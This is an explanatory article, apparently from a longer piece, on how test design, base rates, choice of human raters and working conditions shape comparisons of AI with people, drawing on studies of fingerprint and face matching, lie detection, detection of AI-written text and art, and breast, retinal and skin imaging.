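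| | 50 matching pairs of 100 | 90 matching pairs of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs called a match | 71% | 87% |
| Non-matching pairs called a match | 45% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 81% |

Accuracy rose by 18 points, but people were no better at telling matches from non-matches. The trainees shifted as much as the untrained participants. In police work, calling a non-matching pair a match can implicate an innocent person. Growns and colleagues report that examiners probably see far more matches than non-matches.

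Now imagine an algorithm that gets 75% of each type right. It would beat these people by 75% to 63% on the balanced test but lose by 81% to 75% on the other. People win the second test only because they changed their threshold. If they had kept the same threshold on both tests, they would have scored 69% on the second and lost again. Someone who called every pair a match would beat both people and the algorithm on the second test, with 90%, but would clear no innocent suspects.

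The evidence on faces is more mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when mismatches made up half the pairs, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies that found no significant difference in accuracy. It notes that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were right, while the other researchers didn't. Feedback might teach people how rare mismatches are, and so make them quicker to answer "match".

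Kokje and colleagues tested 78 people who saw an AI's advice on each pair. Accuracy didn't change significantly when the share of mismatches fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, but people became more inclined to answer "match". The accuracy result is weak evidence that people spot rare mismatches equally well. Each condition had 40 pairs, with only four mismatches in the 10% condition and two in the 5% condition, so one unusually easy or hard pair could have changed the result.

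A perfect score on a small number of mismatches also doesn't establish that a system never misses one. Mueller and colleagues used 160 face pairs, 16 of them mismatches, and the face recognition system got every pair right. No participant matched it, even when they could see its answers. A system that makes no errors can't lose, whatever the share of mismatches. But a system that misses 17% of such mismatches on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 16.

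### AI as a lie detector

Lie detection shows most clearly how a bias toward one answer can be mistaken for skill, or for a lack of it. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which an older Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, judged whether people were lying. In one study, which used short interrogations about cheating, the model called most people liars whether or not they were lying. According to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

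People tend to err in the other direction. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which untrained people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Those people judged different recordings, so the comparison is only illustrative, but putting both sets of figures into the formula gives:

| Share of statements that are lies | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
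|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 54% |
| 90% | 79% | 48% |

People and the AI are almost tied when there are equal numbers of lies and truths. A researcher could report a large win for people by using few lies, or a large win for the AI by using many. Most everyday statements are true, so the top row is closer to ordinary life, though lies may be much more common in a group questioned by police.

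Markowitz and Levine saw such a fall in their own results. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the model's accuracy was 42.7% on longer interviews, where people had scored over 70% in earlier research. With a lower, more realistic share of lies, it fell to 15.9%. A judge who called everyone a liar would be right only as often as people lied, so a model with this bias should score very low when lies are rare. If half of the longer interviews contained lies, though, this bias alone wouldn't explain the 42.7%, because calling everyone a liar would have scored 50%.

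The same model showed the opposite bias when people talked about their friends. It judged 71.7% of the statements true and reached 57.7% accuracy, its best result. If half the statements were lies, these figures imply it recognized about 79% of truths and 36% of lies. On a set with 10% lies, it would then score about 75%, and a reader might conclude that it was a decent lie detector.

Some later models also lean toward believing people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on truths and poorly on lies. Models like these would score higher on a test with a realistic proportion of lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, a model that believed everyone would score 90% to human judges' 60% while detecting no lies.

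## How do the choice of people and their working conditions change the gap?

Two groups of people can judge the same items and disagree about whether the AI did better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts that AI systems wrote from a prompt. The 28 readers with graduate training in writing preferred the human excerpts by about six to one on style and eight to one on quality. The 516 college-educated general readers had no clear preference on style and preferred the AI's excerpts on quality.

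Literary quality has no correct answer, so neither group is wrong. The trained readers agreed with one another much more (chance-corrected agreement on quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the second group), but a publisher that sells to the general public might care more about the second group. The choice of people also affects the result on tasks that have correct answers.

### Who the raters are

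Raters may be members of the public, trainees, general professionals, specialists, or people picked for doing well on a trial. A job title is a poor guide to skill at a particular task, so the AI's lead may not shrink along that list. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. Oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of manuscripts in their own field. Knowing their subjects didn't make these people good at spotting AI text. But in another study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy program correctly classified 97% and 99% of personal statements.

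Ramos concluded that people in general don't reliably do better than chance. The review calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of raters and ignored how many items each of them judged. Two raters who score 97% and 99% therefore get an interval from about 33% to 100%, which includes chance, even though nobody can get either score without judging dozens of items. This caution makes sense if the question is how application raters do in general, but it hides the fact that these two could do the task.

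Headlines often leave out which group of people was tested, as in the Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), or get the group wrong, for example by calling internists emergency doctors.

Picking raters for talent can select people who were only lucky. If 100 people guess at 20 yes-or-no items, about two will get at least 15 right. A researcher has to test those two again on new items before reporting them as experts.

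### One rater or a panel

If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. All three are right on 42% of items (0.75³), and exactly two are right on another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). With five such raters, the majority vote is right 90% of the time. An AI that is right 82% of the time would therefore beat the average rater but lose to either panel.

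Real raters tend to fail on the same items, which shrinks this gain. Suppose each rater is right on 95% of the easier half of the items and 55% of the harder half. Each still scores 75% overall:

| Human baseline | Independent errors | Half the items easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 84% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 90% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the AI beats both panels. Voting helps even less if the test includes items that most people get wrong, because a larger panel is more likely to get those items wrong. If a fifth of the items are like that, even a very large panel can't score much above 80%.

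A researcher can raise the human baseline further by taking the best human answer on each item. If two independent raters are each right 75% of the time, at least one is right on 94% of items. No real pair could score 94% on yes-or-no questions, because when they disagreed they wouldn't know who was right. The method makes more sense when people can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, had at least two specialists attempt each task and used the better attempt as the baseline. A laboratory could do the same by running both plans and keeping the better result. But the AI should then get as many attempts as the people.

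### Spotting AI-written text

Earlier research suggested that people are very poor at recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes studies in which people were 50–52% accurate on self-presentations, across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% accurate on poems. Training people to recognize text from GPT-3, an early model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

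*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found people who could do far better. The study used 300 nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to match the titles, subtitles and approximate lengths of the human articles. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro each wrote the AI articles for one batch. Of the other two batches, one used GPT-4o articles that had gone through a paraphraser, and the other used o1-pro articles written with instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing.

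On the first batch, four people who didn't use language models for writing were right about 52% of the time, compared with about 95% for five people who often used them. The first group was almost as confident as the second (4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale).

Only the five experts went on to judge all 300 articles. Their percentages, and those of the automatic detectors, correspond to these error counts:

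| Judge | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles flagged (of 150) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best expert | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Average expert | 19.6 | 8.4 | 28 |
| Weakest expert | 61 | 3 | 64 |
| Pangram, version for disguised text | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o with the best prompt | 33 | 16 | 49 |

Pangram, a commercial detector, made fewer errors than any individual expert. The experts' vote made one error and Pangram made five, but this difference is too small to show which is better. Both "AI detector beats every human expert" and "humans match the best AI detector" would be true headlines. The choice of AI matters as much, since GPT-4o did worse than four of the five experts.

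Voting helped these experts about as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The vote made one error, and independent errors at the same rates on each batch would have led to one or two on average. Russell and colleagues think the panel did well because its members looked for different clues. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, another judged whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third paid attention to the flow of the argument. The vote also hid a serious failure by the weakest expert, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and so missed 25 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and all 30 of the disguised ones.

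The title suggests that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good detectors, but the study also selected its experts by how well they detected AI text. One of the first five recruits did almost perfectly, so the team recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. Five of the ten passed a five-question test of hard articles, and four of those got at least 90% of the first batch right, so six of the ten didn't qualify. Some may have been unlucky, because a person with a 75% chance of getting each question right would fail the five-question test 37% of the time.

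This selection inflates the experts' scores on the first batch, but not on the other 240 articles, which were new to them. Their accuracy on those averaged about 90%. Some of the drop from 95% is probably because those articles were harder. The study is good evidence that some people could detect the AI writing of early 2025 very well, but weaker evidence about how common such people are.

### Newer models and missing raters

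*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2025 study, tested ten newer models as detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with a simple prompt, recognized 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the latest version of Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. General-purpose models have therefore caught up with specialized detectors since 2025.

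No people judged these documents, so the study can't show whether AI has overtaken the experts. The gap between Carbon's 97% and the panel's 99.3% from 2025 doesn't show that people still lead, because the newer test includes student essays, peer reviews and fiction, and more recent models wrote some of its texts. The panel's perfect record on human-written articles is also less certain than Carbon's near-perfect one, because a panel that wrongly flagged 2% of such articles would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 150.

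Old human scores can overstate or understate how well people would do now. Newer models may write in ways that fool the experts tested earlier, as o1-pro fooled one of them, but people have also had more practice at reading AI text. Evidence about human performance is also missing for harder tests. Epoch AI gave three commercial detectors AI text that imitated a particular author's style. The detectors missed up to one in five of these texts, The Decoder reported, though they caught nearly all plain AI text. Nobody knows whether a panel of experts would have caught more of the imitations.

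Two other studies with human raters reached opposite conclusions. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues set out to find the upper limit of human accuracy, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tested 1,054 members of the public on news passages and concluded that people can't tell.

The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. About 98% of the passages were machine-written, by models from 2024 or earlier. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human-written passages. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five passages would have made at least 5,270 judgements. Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate, which suggests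 that some people could tell the difference.

### Practice, warning, pay and help

People can score very differently under different conditions. In one small study in the review by Ramos, women who had been warned that their conversation partner might be an AI correctly judged whether it was one 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been warned. The 52% figure is the better guide to whether a chatbot could pass unnoticed, while the 85% better reflects an alert person's ability to detect one.

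Practice with feedback also helps people detect AI-generated text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved significantly, although each person saw only 17 scored pairs. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Testing people without feedback against a trained detector therefore compares beginners with a system that has already been corrected on many labelled examples.

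Showing texts in pairs also raises scores, because a rater only has to decide which of the two looks more like AI. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for shifting thresholds, a person who gets 75% of single texts right would get about 83% of pairs right with the same skill. A human score on pairs shouldn't be compared with an AI's accuracy on single texts.

Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. Russell and colleagues paid raters $2 an article, gave them at least a week for each batch and required a written explanation of every answer. They did so partly because crowd workers in an earlier study had spent only seconds on long texts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, argues that poor conditions can make people look less able than they are, just as a poor prompt can make a model look less able. It recommends considering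 more time, useful tools and rewards for good performance.

Raters may also be able to use reference works, software, colleagues or the history of the case. The doctors in Microsoft's study did worse without reference materials, but help can also make the human baseline too high. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people had eight hours for each of six research tasks and could use AI tools, so their scores may partly reflect the tools' ability.

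### Artists, crowd workers and detectors on the same images

An early study of art tested several kinds of rater and several detectors on one collection of images. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, collected 280 human artworks and 350 images from five AI generators. Detectors judged the whole collection, and each person judged a random sample of 20 images:

| Judge | Accuracy | Human art flagged | AI images missed |
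|---|---|---|---|
| 177 crowd workers | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Illuminarty (detector) | 73% | 67% | 5% |
| Optic (detector) | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Hive (detector) | 98% | 0% | 3% |

Hive beat every human group, while Illuminarty beat only the crowd workers. Two research tools did little better than guessing. The ranking of the groups is plausible, but the way Ha and colleagues recruited them may have widened the differences. The professional artists were volunteers from social media, who were probably keener than most. The experts were artists whom team members already knew to have experience spotting AI images.

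The team also dropped all "not sure" answers, which lets a judge skip the images it finds hardest. Hive gave uncertain answers for only 0.5% of the images, so if people chose "not sure" more often, dropping those answers raised people's scores more than Hive's.

These scores are for individuals. If five experts were each 83% accurate and made errors independently, their majority vote would be about 96% accurate, close to Hive's score. A real panel would probably gain less, because the experts tended to make the same kind of mistake, taking a human artist's slip as a sign of AI.

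Experts did relatively better on images altered with Glaze, a program that artists use to stop AI from copying their style. All the experts used Glaze on their own work. They missed 9% of the altered AI images and Hive missed 21%, but Hive was still more accurate overall (88% to 83%).

The team also tried pairing Hive with one expert and taking the more confident answer. The pair scored 92% on unaltered images, worse than Hive alone, and 93% on altered images, better than either Hive or the expert alone. Whether pairing raises or lowers a score therefore depends on the items. The image generators dated from early 2024, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

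### Which people should the AI have to beat?

One view is that an AI should be compared with the people it would replace or assist, working as they normally do. The critics who objected to the working conditions in the Microsoft and crowd-worker studies argued from this view. A school deciding whether to buy a detector needs to know how well its own teachers spot AI essays. It gains little from knowing that five carefully chosen freelancers could do better, unless it can hire them. At $2 each, the five would cost $10 an article, while Desai and colleagues put Pangram's price at about 38 cents for a document of average length.

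The other view is that AI should be compared with the best performance people can achieve. Russell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both looked for that upper limit, and *TasteVal* paid specialists to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The argument for this view is that current workers may lack training, time or a second opinion, and if an AI beats them, providing these may be a better solution than buying the AI.

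Both views are reasonable, because they support different claims:

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Replacing our staff with the AI would reduce errors | The staff, with their usual tools and colleagues |
| The AI would help our staff | The staff with the AI, the staff without it, and the AI alone |
| The AI does better than most people | A representative sample of the public |
| The AI does better than any person or team can | The best available people, prepared, well paid and working together |

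Researchers most often go wrong by testing the public and then claiming that no human can do the task. Failures by ordinary people, however many, don't prove that nobody can recognize AI text, and a few people who succeed repeatedly on new items are enough to disprove it. The reverse mistake is to treat a loss to an elite panel as proof that an AI is useless. An AI that loses to the best forensic examiners or professional forecasters may still do better than whoever would otherwise make the decision.

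Researchers can reasonably bar people from using a tool that would give away the answer, as the internet could have done with Microsoft's published cases. Even then, they could block the pages with the answers or use unpublished cases, which would leave doctors more of the tools they normally rely on. Researchers can also reasonably bar people from using AI when they want to measure human ability. *TasteVal* limited this ban, letting specialists use the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test but not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Unaided raters are also the right ones to test if the question is whether a casual reader would be fooled.

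None of these reasons supports a claim about replacing professionals who use the tools every day. If doctors had to work from memory, a researcher can claim only that the AI beat doctors working from memory.

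## What happened when AI was compared with doctors reading images?

Researchers have compared AI with radiologists at breast screening in laboratories, on old clinic records and in live clinics, and which did better has depended heavily on the setting. In screening, women without symptoms have mammograms (breast X-rays), and radiologists find cancer in about six to eight of every 1,000. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss any disagreement, while in the US usually only one reads it. A cancer that surfaces before the next screening is called an interval cancer.

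### Google's comparison in 2020

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) first compared a Google system with the decisions radiologists had made in clinics years earlier. The AI's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower in the US and 1.2 points lower in the UK. Its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower in the US and 2.7 points lower in the UK.

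This comparison avoided some problems of enriched tests. About 22% of the 3,097 American women had cancer, but the original radiologists had read their mammograms during normal work, when cancer was rare. The analysis also gave extra weight to women who had never had a biopsy, to make the mix more normal. But the American baseline looks weak. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, note that the radiologists' sensitivity (48%) and specificity (81%) were below the usual level, and that the cases or the radiologists could be the reason. The comparison also counted any cancer found within 27 months, some of which may not have been visible on the original image.

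McKinney and colleagues then had six American radiologists read mammograms from 500 of the women. A quarter of these women had cancer, a quarter had had a biopsy that found none, and half had never had a biopsy. Nobody told the radiologists these proportions. They had ten years' experience on average, though only two had specialist training in breast imaging. They saw details such as each woman's age and family history and, in 43% of cases, earlier mammograms, while the AI had only the current images. The AI still beat all six, with an AUC of 0.740 against the radiologists' average of 0.625.

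The extra information favored the radiologists, but the choice of women without cancer probably favored the AI. A third of those women had had a biopsy, so a doctor had once seen something suspicious. People tend to misread images like these, which are a small minority in ordinary screening. The radiologists' AUC of 0.625 isn't far above guessing, so it is a poor guide to how well they read ordinary mammograms.

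### Clinic records against laboratory tests

Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the committee that advises the UK on screening. In three studies based on the clinic records of 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Every system compared with the joint decision of two radiologists was less accurate than that decision. In five laboratory studies totalling only 1,086 women, the AI side was more accurate in all five.

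The contrast is real, but the counts exaggerate it. Of the 36 systems, 31 were entries in one competition and another combined the best eight entries, and all 32 lost on the same set of Swedish women. Of the remaining four, two beat a single radiologist and two lost. In the laboratory, three of the five studies gave the AI's advice to radiologists and compared them with radiologists working without it. Only two tested AI against people. The table shows those two and the best AI result from each of the three studies of records:

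| Items | Share with cancer | Human baseline | Sensitivity, AI v. human | Specificity, AI v. human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, 3,097 US women | 22% | One radiologist | 56% v. 48% | 84% v. 81% |
| Records, 8,805 Swedish women | 8% | First of two radiologists | 82% v. 77% | 97% (set equal) |
| Records, 68,008 Swedish women | 1% | First of two radiologists | 77% (set equal) | 92.5% v. 96.7% |
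| Laboratory, 285 US women | 46% | Average of five | 96% v. 82% | 67% (set equal) |
| Laboratory, 199 Dutch examinations | 40% | Average of nine | 80% v. 77% | 79% (set equal) |

"Set equal" means that researchers chose the AI's threshold to match the radiologists on that measure. The AI in the third row combines eight competition entries. The top row is Google's study. The AI's lead there is smaller than the one given above because Freeman and colleagues used results from a version trained only on British images. In the bottom row, the AI's three-point lead has a confidence interval from about −6 to 13 points, so that study could equally be called a tie.

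### Why the two kinds of study differ

The laboratory radiologists wrongly flagged 33% and 21% of the cases without cancer, while the first readers in the Swedish clinics flagged about 3%. Part of this difference is probably a shift in threshold, which Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also saw in their enriched set. But a shift in threshold alone wouldn't put the laboratory radiologists below the AI's ROC curve. They would also have to find the cases harder to tell apart, or be worse at telling cases apart than radiologists in the clinic.

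Researchers chose hard cases for the laboratory tests. They picked some of the Dutch examinations for their perceived difficulty. In two of the studies of AI advice, a radiologist removed images with obvious signs of cancer. A third study used only cancers that radiologists had missed in practice, which favors the AI.

Adding more cancers to a test set doesn't by itself make AI outperform radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used 13,896 examinations, of which 1,254 (9%) were from women with cancer, but it took the radiologists' assessments from their normal clinical work. At the same specificity of 97.6%, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%. The study tested one AI system in one country, but its results suggest that hard cases and artificial working conditions helped AI more in laboratory studies than the number of cancers did.

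Studies of clinic records can also be unfair to AI. Doctors order a biopsy when a radiologist is suspicious, so they soon confirm most cancers that radiologists flag. If only the AI flags a woman, nobody investigates, and her result counts as a false alarm unless she is diagnosed with cancer before the follow-up ends. The two Swedish studies followed women for 12 months, compared with 27 months in Google's American data. The shorter follow-up probably caused some of the AI's correct answers to be counted as errors.

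Danish data show how much depends on which cancers count. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covered 249,402 screenings, just over four years' worth from one region, with no enrichment. These are the results with the AI's threshold set to match the specificity of the first radiologist:

| Cancers counted | Number | Found by first radiologist | Found by AI |
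|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,476 | 1,252 (85%) | 1,156 (78%) |
| Interval cancers | 557 | 39 (7%) | 117 (21%) |
| All | 2,033 | 1,291 (64%) | 1,273 (63%) |

The radiologists clearly win if only cancers found at screening are counted, but the AI scores three times as high as they do if only interval cancers are counted. In both of those rows, cancers are included based on whether the clinic's two-radiologist procedure had caught them. Only the bottom row is a fair comparison, and there the AI and the radiologists score almost the same.

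The AI systems also varied in quality. In the smaller Swedish study, the best commercial system found 82% of cancers and the other two found 67%, all at nearly the same specificity. A researcher who tested only one system could have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they chose. Another weakness was that only one of the 12 studies reviewed by Freeman and colleagues had fixed the AI's threshold in advance. Small studies in which AI did worse than doctors may also have gone unpublished, though the review doesn't provide evidence of this.

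More recent studies show a similar but smaller contrast. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In laboratory studies of ordinary digital mammograms, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. In records of unselected women screened consecutively, AI and radiologists performed about equally well.

### The test that British readers have to take

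Everyone who reads screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) takes a regular test called PERFORMS. Experts choose the mammograms in each set, which come from 60 women, to be challenging and to include many cancers. In 2023, AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that Chen and colleagues had given two sets to a commercial AI system and compared it with 552 human readers. The AI had an AUC of 0.93 and the readers averaged 0.88, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15).

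AuntMinnie called this "comparable performance", but the sets contained only 70 breasts with cancer, too few to rule out a real difference. At the developer's recommended threshold, the AI had lower sensitivity than the readers (84% vs. 90%) and higher specificity (89% vs. 76%).

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, tested the same version of the AI on ten sets, with 318 cancerous breasts and 1,258 readers. The AUCs were 0.942 for the AI and 0.878 for the average reader, and this time the difference was significant. The gap had barely changed, but with more items the finding for the same AI went from "comparable" to better than the human readers.

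The team also scored whether each judge had marked the cancer in the right place. Without this check, a judge could get credit for flagging a breast with cancer while marking the wrong spot. Under the stricter scoring, the AI's AUC fell to 0.929 and the readers' fell to 0.851, which slightly widened the AI's lead.

These readers were a strong baseline. They have to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, about ten times the American minimum, which may be one reason why Google's AI led by less in the UK than in the US. But the test differed from their usual work. They knew that the sets contained many cancers, and they couldn't compare a mammogram with earlier ones from the same woman. On average they wrongly flagged 21% of breasts without cancer, while the UK screening program wrongly flags about 3% of women. AUC largely corrects for a lower threshold for flagging cancer, but not for the missing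 mammograms. The AI didn't see earlier images either, but that is a greater disadvantage for people who normally rely on them.

### AI reading alone in real screening populations

Freeman and colleagues found no study that had tested AI on women as they came in for screening, but several now exist. In Stockholm in 2021 and 2022, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. A flag from the AI alone could therefore lead to a biopsy, which removes much of the bias in studies of old records.

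Of the 269 cancers that doctors confirmed, the two radiologists together had flagged 250 and the AI alone had flagged 246. The AI caught 19 that neither radiologist had flagged and missed 23 that at least one of them had caught. This is a very good result for a single reader against a pair. It doesn't show that AI could run screening unsupervised, because people still ruled out the false alarms, whether the AI or a radiologist had raised them.

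Google has also tested a later version of its system. In March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported results on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, but the AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% versus 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the study followed women for 39 months. British women are invited for screening every three years, so the cancers counted include those found at the next screening.

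For every 1,000 women, the AI would have found about two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the extra detections are less certain than the extra false alarms, because in a study of old records, researchers have to assume that doctors would have found the cancer if they had followed up the AI's warning. The figures also compare the AI with one reader, although the NHS normally uses two.

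The same project then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The researchers had to reset the threshold because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones. According to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*, the AI at first flagged more women than the target allowed, and after the adjustment it still flagged more than the human readers did. A threshold that works on one set of real patients may therefore fail on another, even within the same country.

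Clinics can also let AI decide alone on only the easiest cases. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, in which one strategy removed low-risk mammograms from the radiologists' reading list. Their workload fell by more than 60% and cancer detection rose by over 15%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, but recalls rose by about 14%. With this approach, the AI only has to be reliable when it marks a mammogram as clear, which is a much weaker requirement than beating radiologists on every case.

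### A trial of radiologists with AI

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial that compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, not AI alone with radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

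| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Random assignment solves most of the problems described so far. Nobody picked the cases, cancer was as rare as it normally is, and the radiologists were making real decisions about patients. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

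But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists do better with this AI than without it, but can't show whether the AI alone would do better than radiologists alone. An AI could improve screening even if it were worse than radiologists overall, as long as it caught cancers they missed or sent the difficult cases to two readers. The team plans to run the AI on the mammograms from the group screened without it, which would allow a direct comparison.

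Interval cancers count as misses in the sensitivity figures. The reported figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That increase accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise in sensitivity, and a small fall in interval cancers accounts for the rest. The fall could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

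Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. They may not explain the whole gain, though, because the AI group did better on invasive cancers but not on early cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which include many of the harmless ones. Results from the next round of screening should help settle the question.

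### Photographs that the AI couldn't read

Many tests leave out images that clinics have to read. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for example, excluded women with breast implants or past breast surgery, as well as mammograms of poor technical quality.

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors look for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues tested an earlier Google system in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2016) and reported an AUC of 0.991 on their larger test set. They calculated it from 8,788 of the set's 9,963 photographs, leaving out the 12% that weren't fully gradable.

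Google later took its system to clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and some of the rejected ones looked readable to them.

The effect of rejected photographs on accuracy depends on how the clinic treats those patients. Suppose an AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on readable photographs and rejects 21% of photographs, whether or not the patient has the disease. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photograph to a specialist, sensitivity rises to 92% but specificity falls to 75%. If it sends them home, sensitivity falls to 71%. Human graders can't read every photograph either, so a fair test would give the AI and the graders the full set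 and count the rejections.

### Skin lesions without the patient

Dermatologists normally ask about a lesion's history, touch it and compare it with the rest of the patient's skin, but in many reader studies they see only a single photograph. In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle, Fink and colleagues gave 58 dermatologists some of this missing information. Adding close-up photographs and information about the patient to a magnified image raised their specificity from 71% to 76% and their sensitivity slightly. The AI's specificity was still higher, at 82.5%, so the lack of this information explained only some of its lead.

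Seeing the patient may make a bigger difference. In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) found that an AI and a group of dermatologists were about equally good at recognizing cancer from photographs. But doctors who had examined patients in person had higher sensitivity than the AI (70% vs. 63%) and higher specificity (96% vs. 90%).

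Test builders can also favour an AI by including only the types of lesion it was trained on. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reported on a competition that added other types. The algorithms beat expert dermatologists in most of the familiar categories, but on the unfamiliar ones the experts were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The experts' score is also poor, but a test limited to familiar lesions would have missed the one area where they had a large lead. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the images of unfamiliar lesions as malignant, which in a clinic could lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

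## What do the 2026 studies of AI and doctors' diagnoses show?

Reading a scan or a photograph is usually only one step in a diagnosis. Two studies published in *Science* in 2026, one in April and one by Microsoft in October, tested a larger part of the task by having language models and doctors diagnose patients from written information. The AI outscored the doctors in both, but its lead on diagnosis ranged from 3 to 61 percentage points, depending on the patients, the doctors and what the doctors could look up.

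### Emergency patients in Boston

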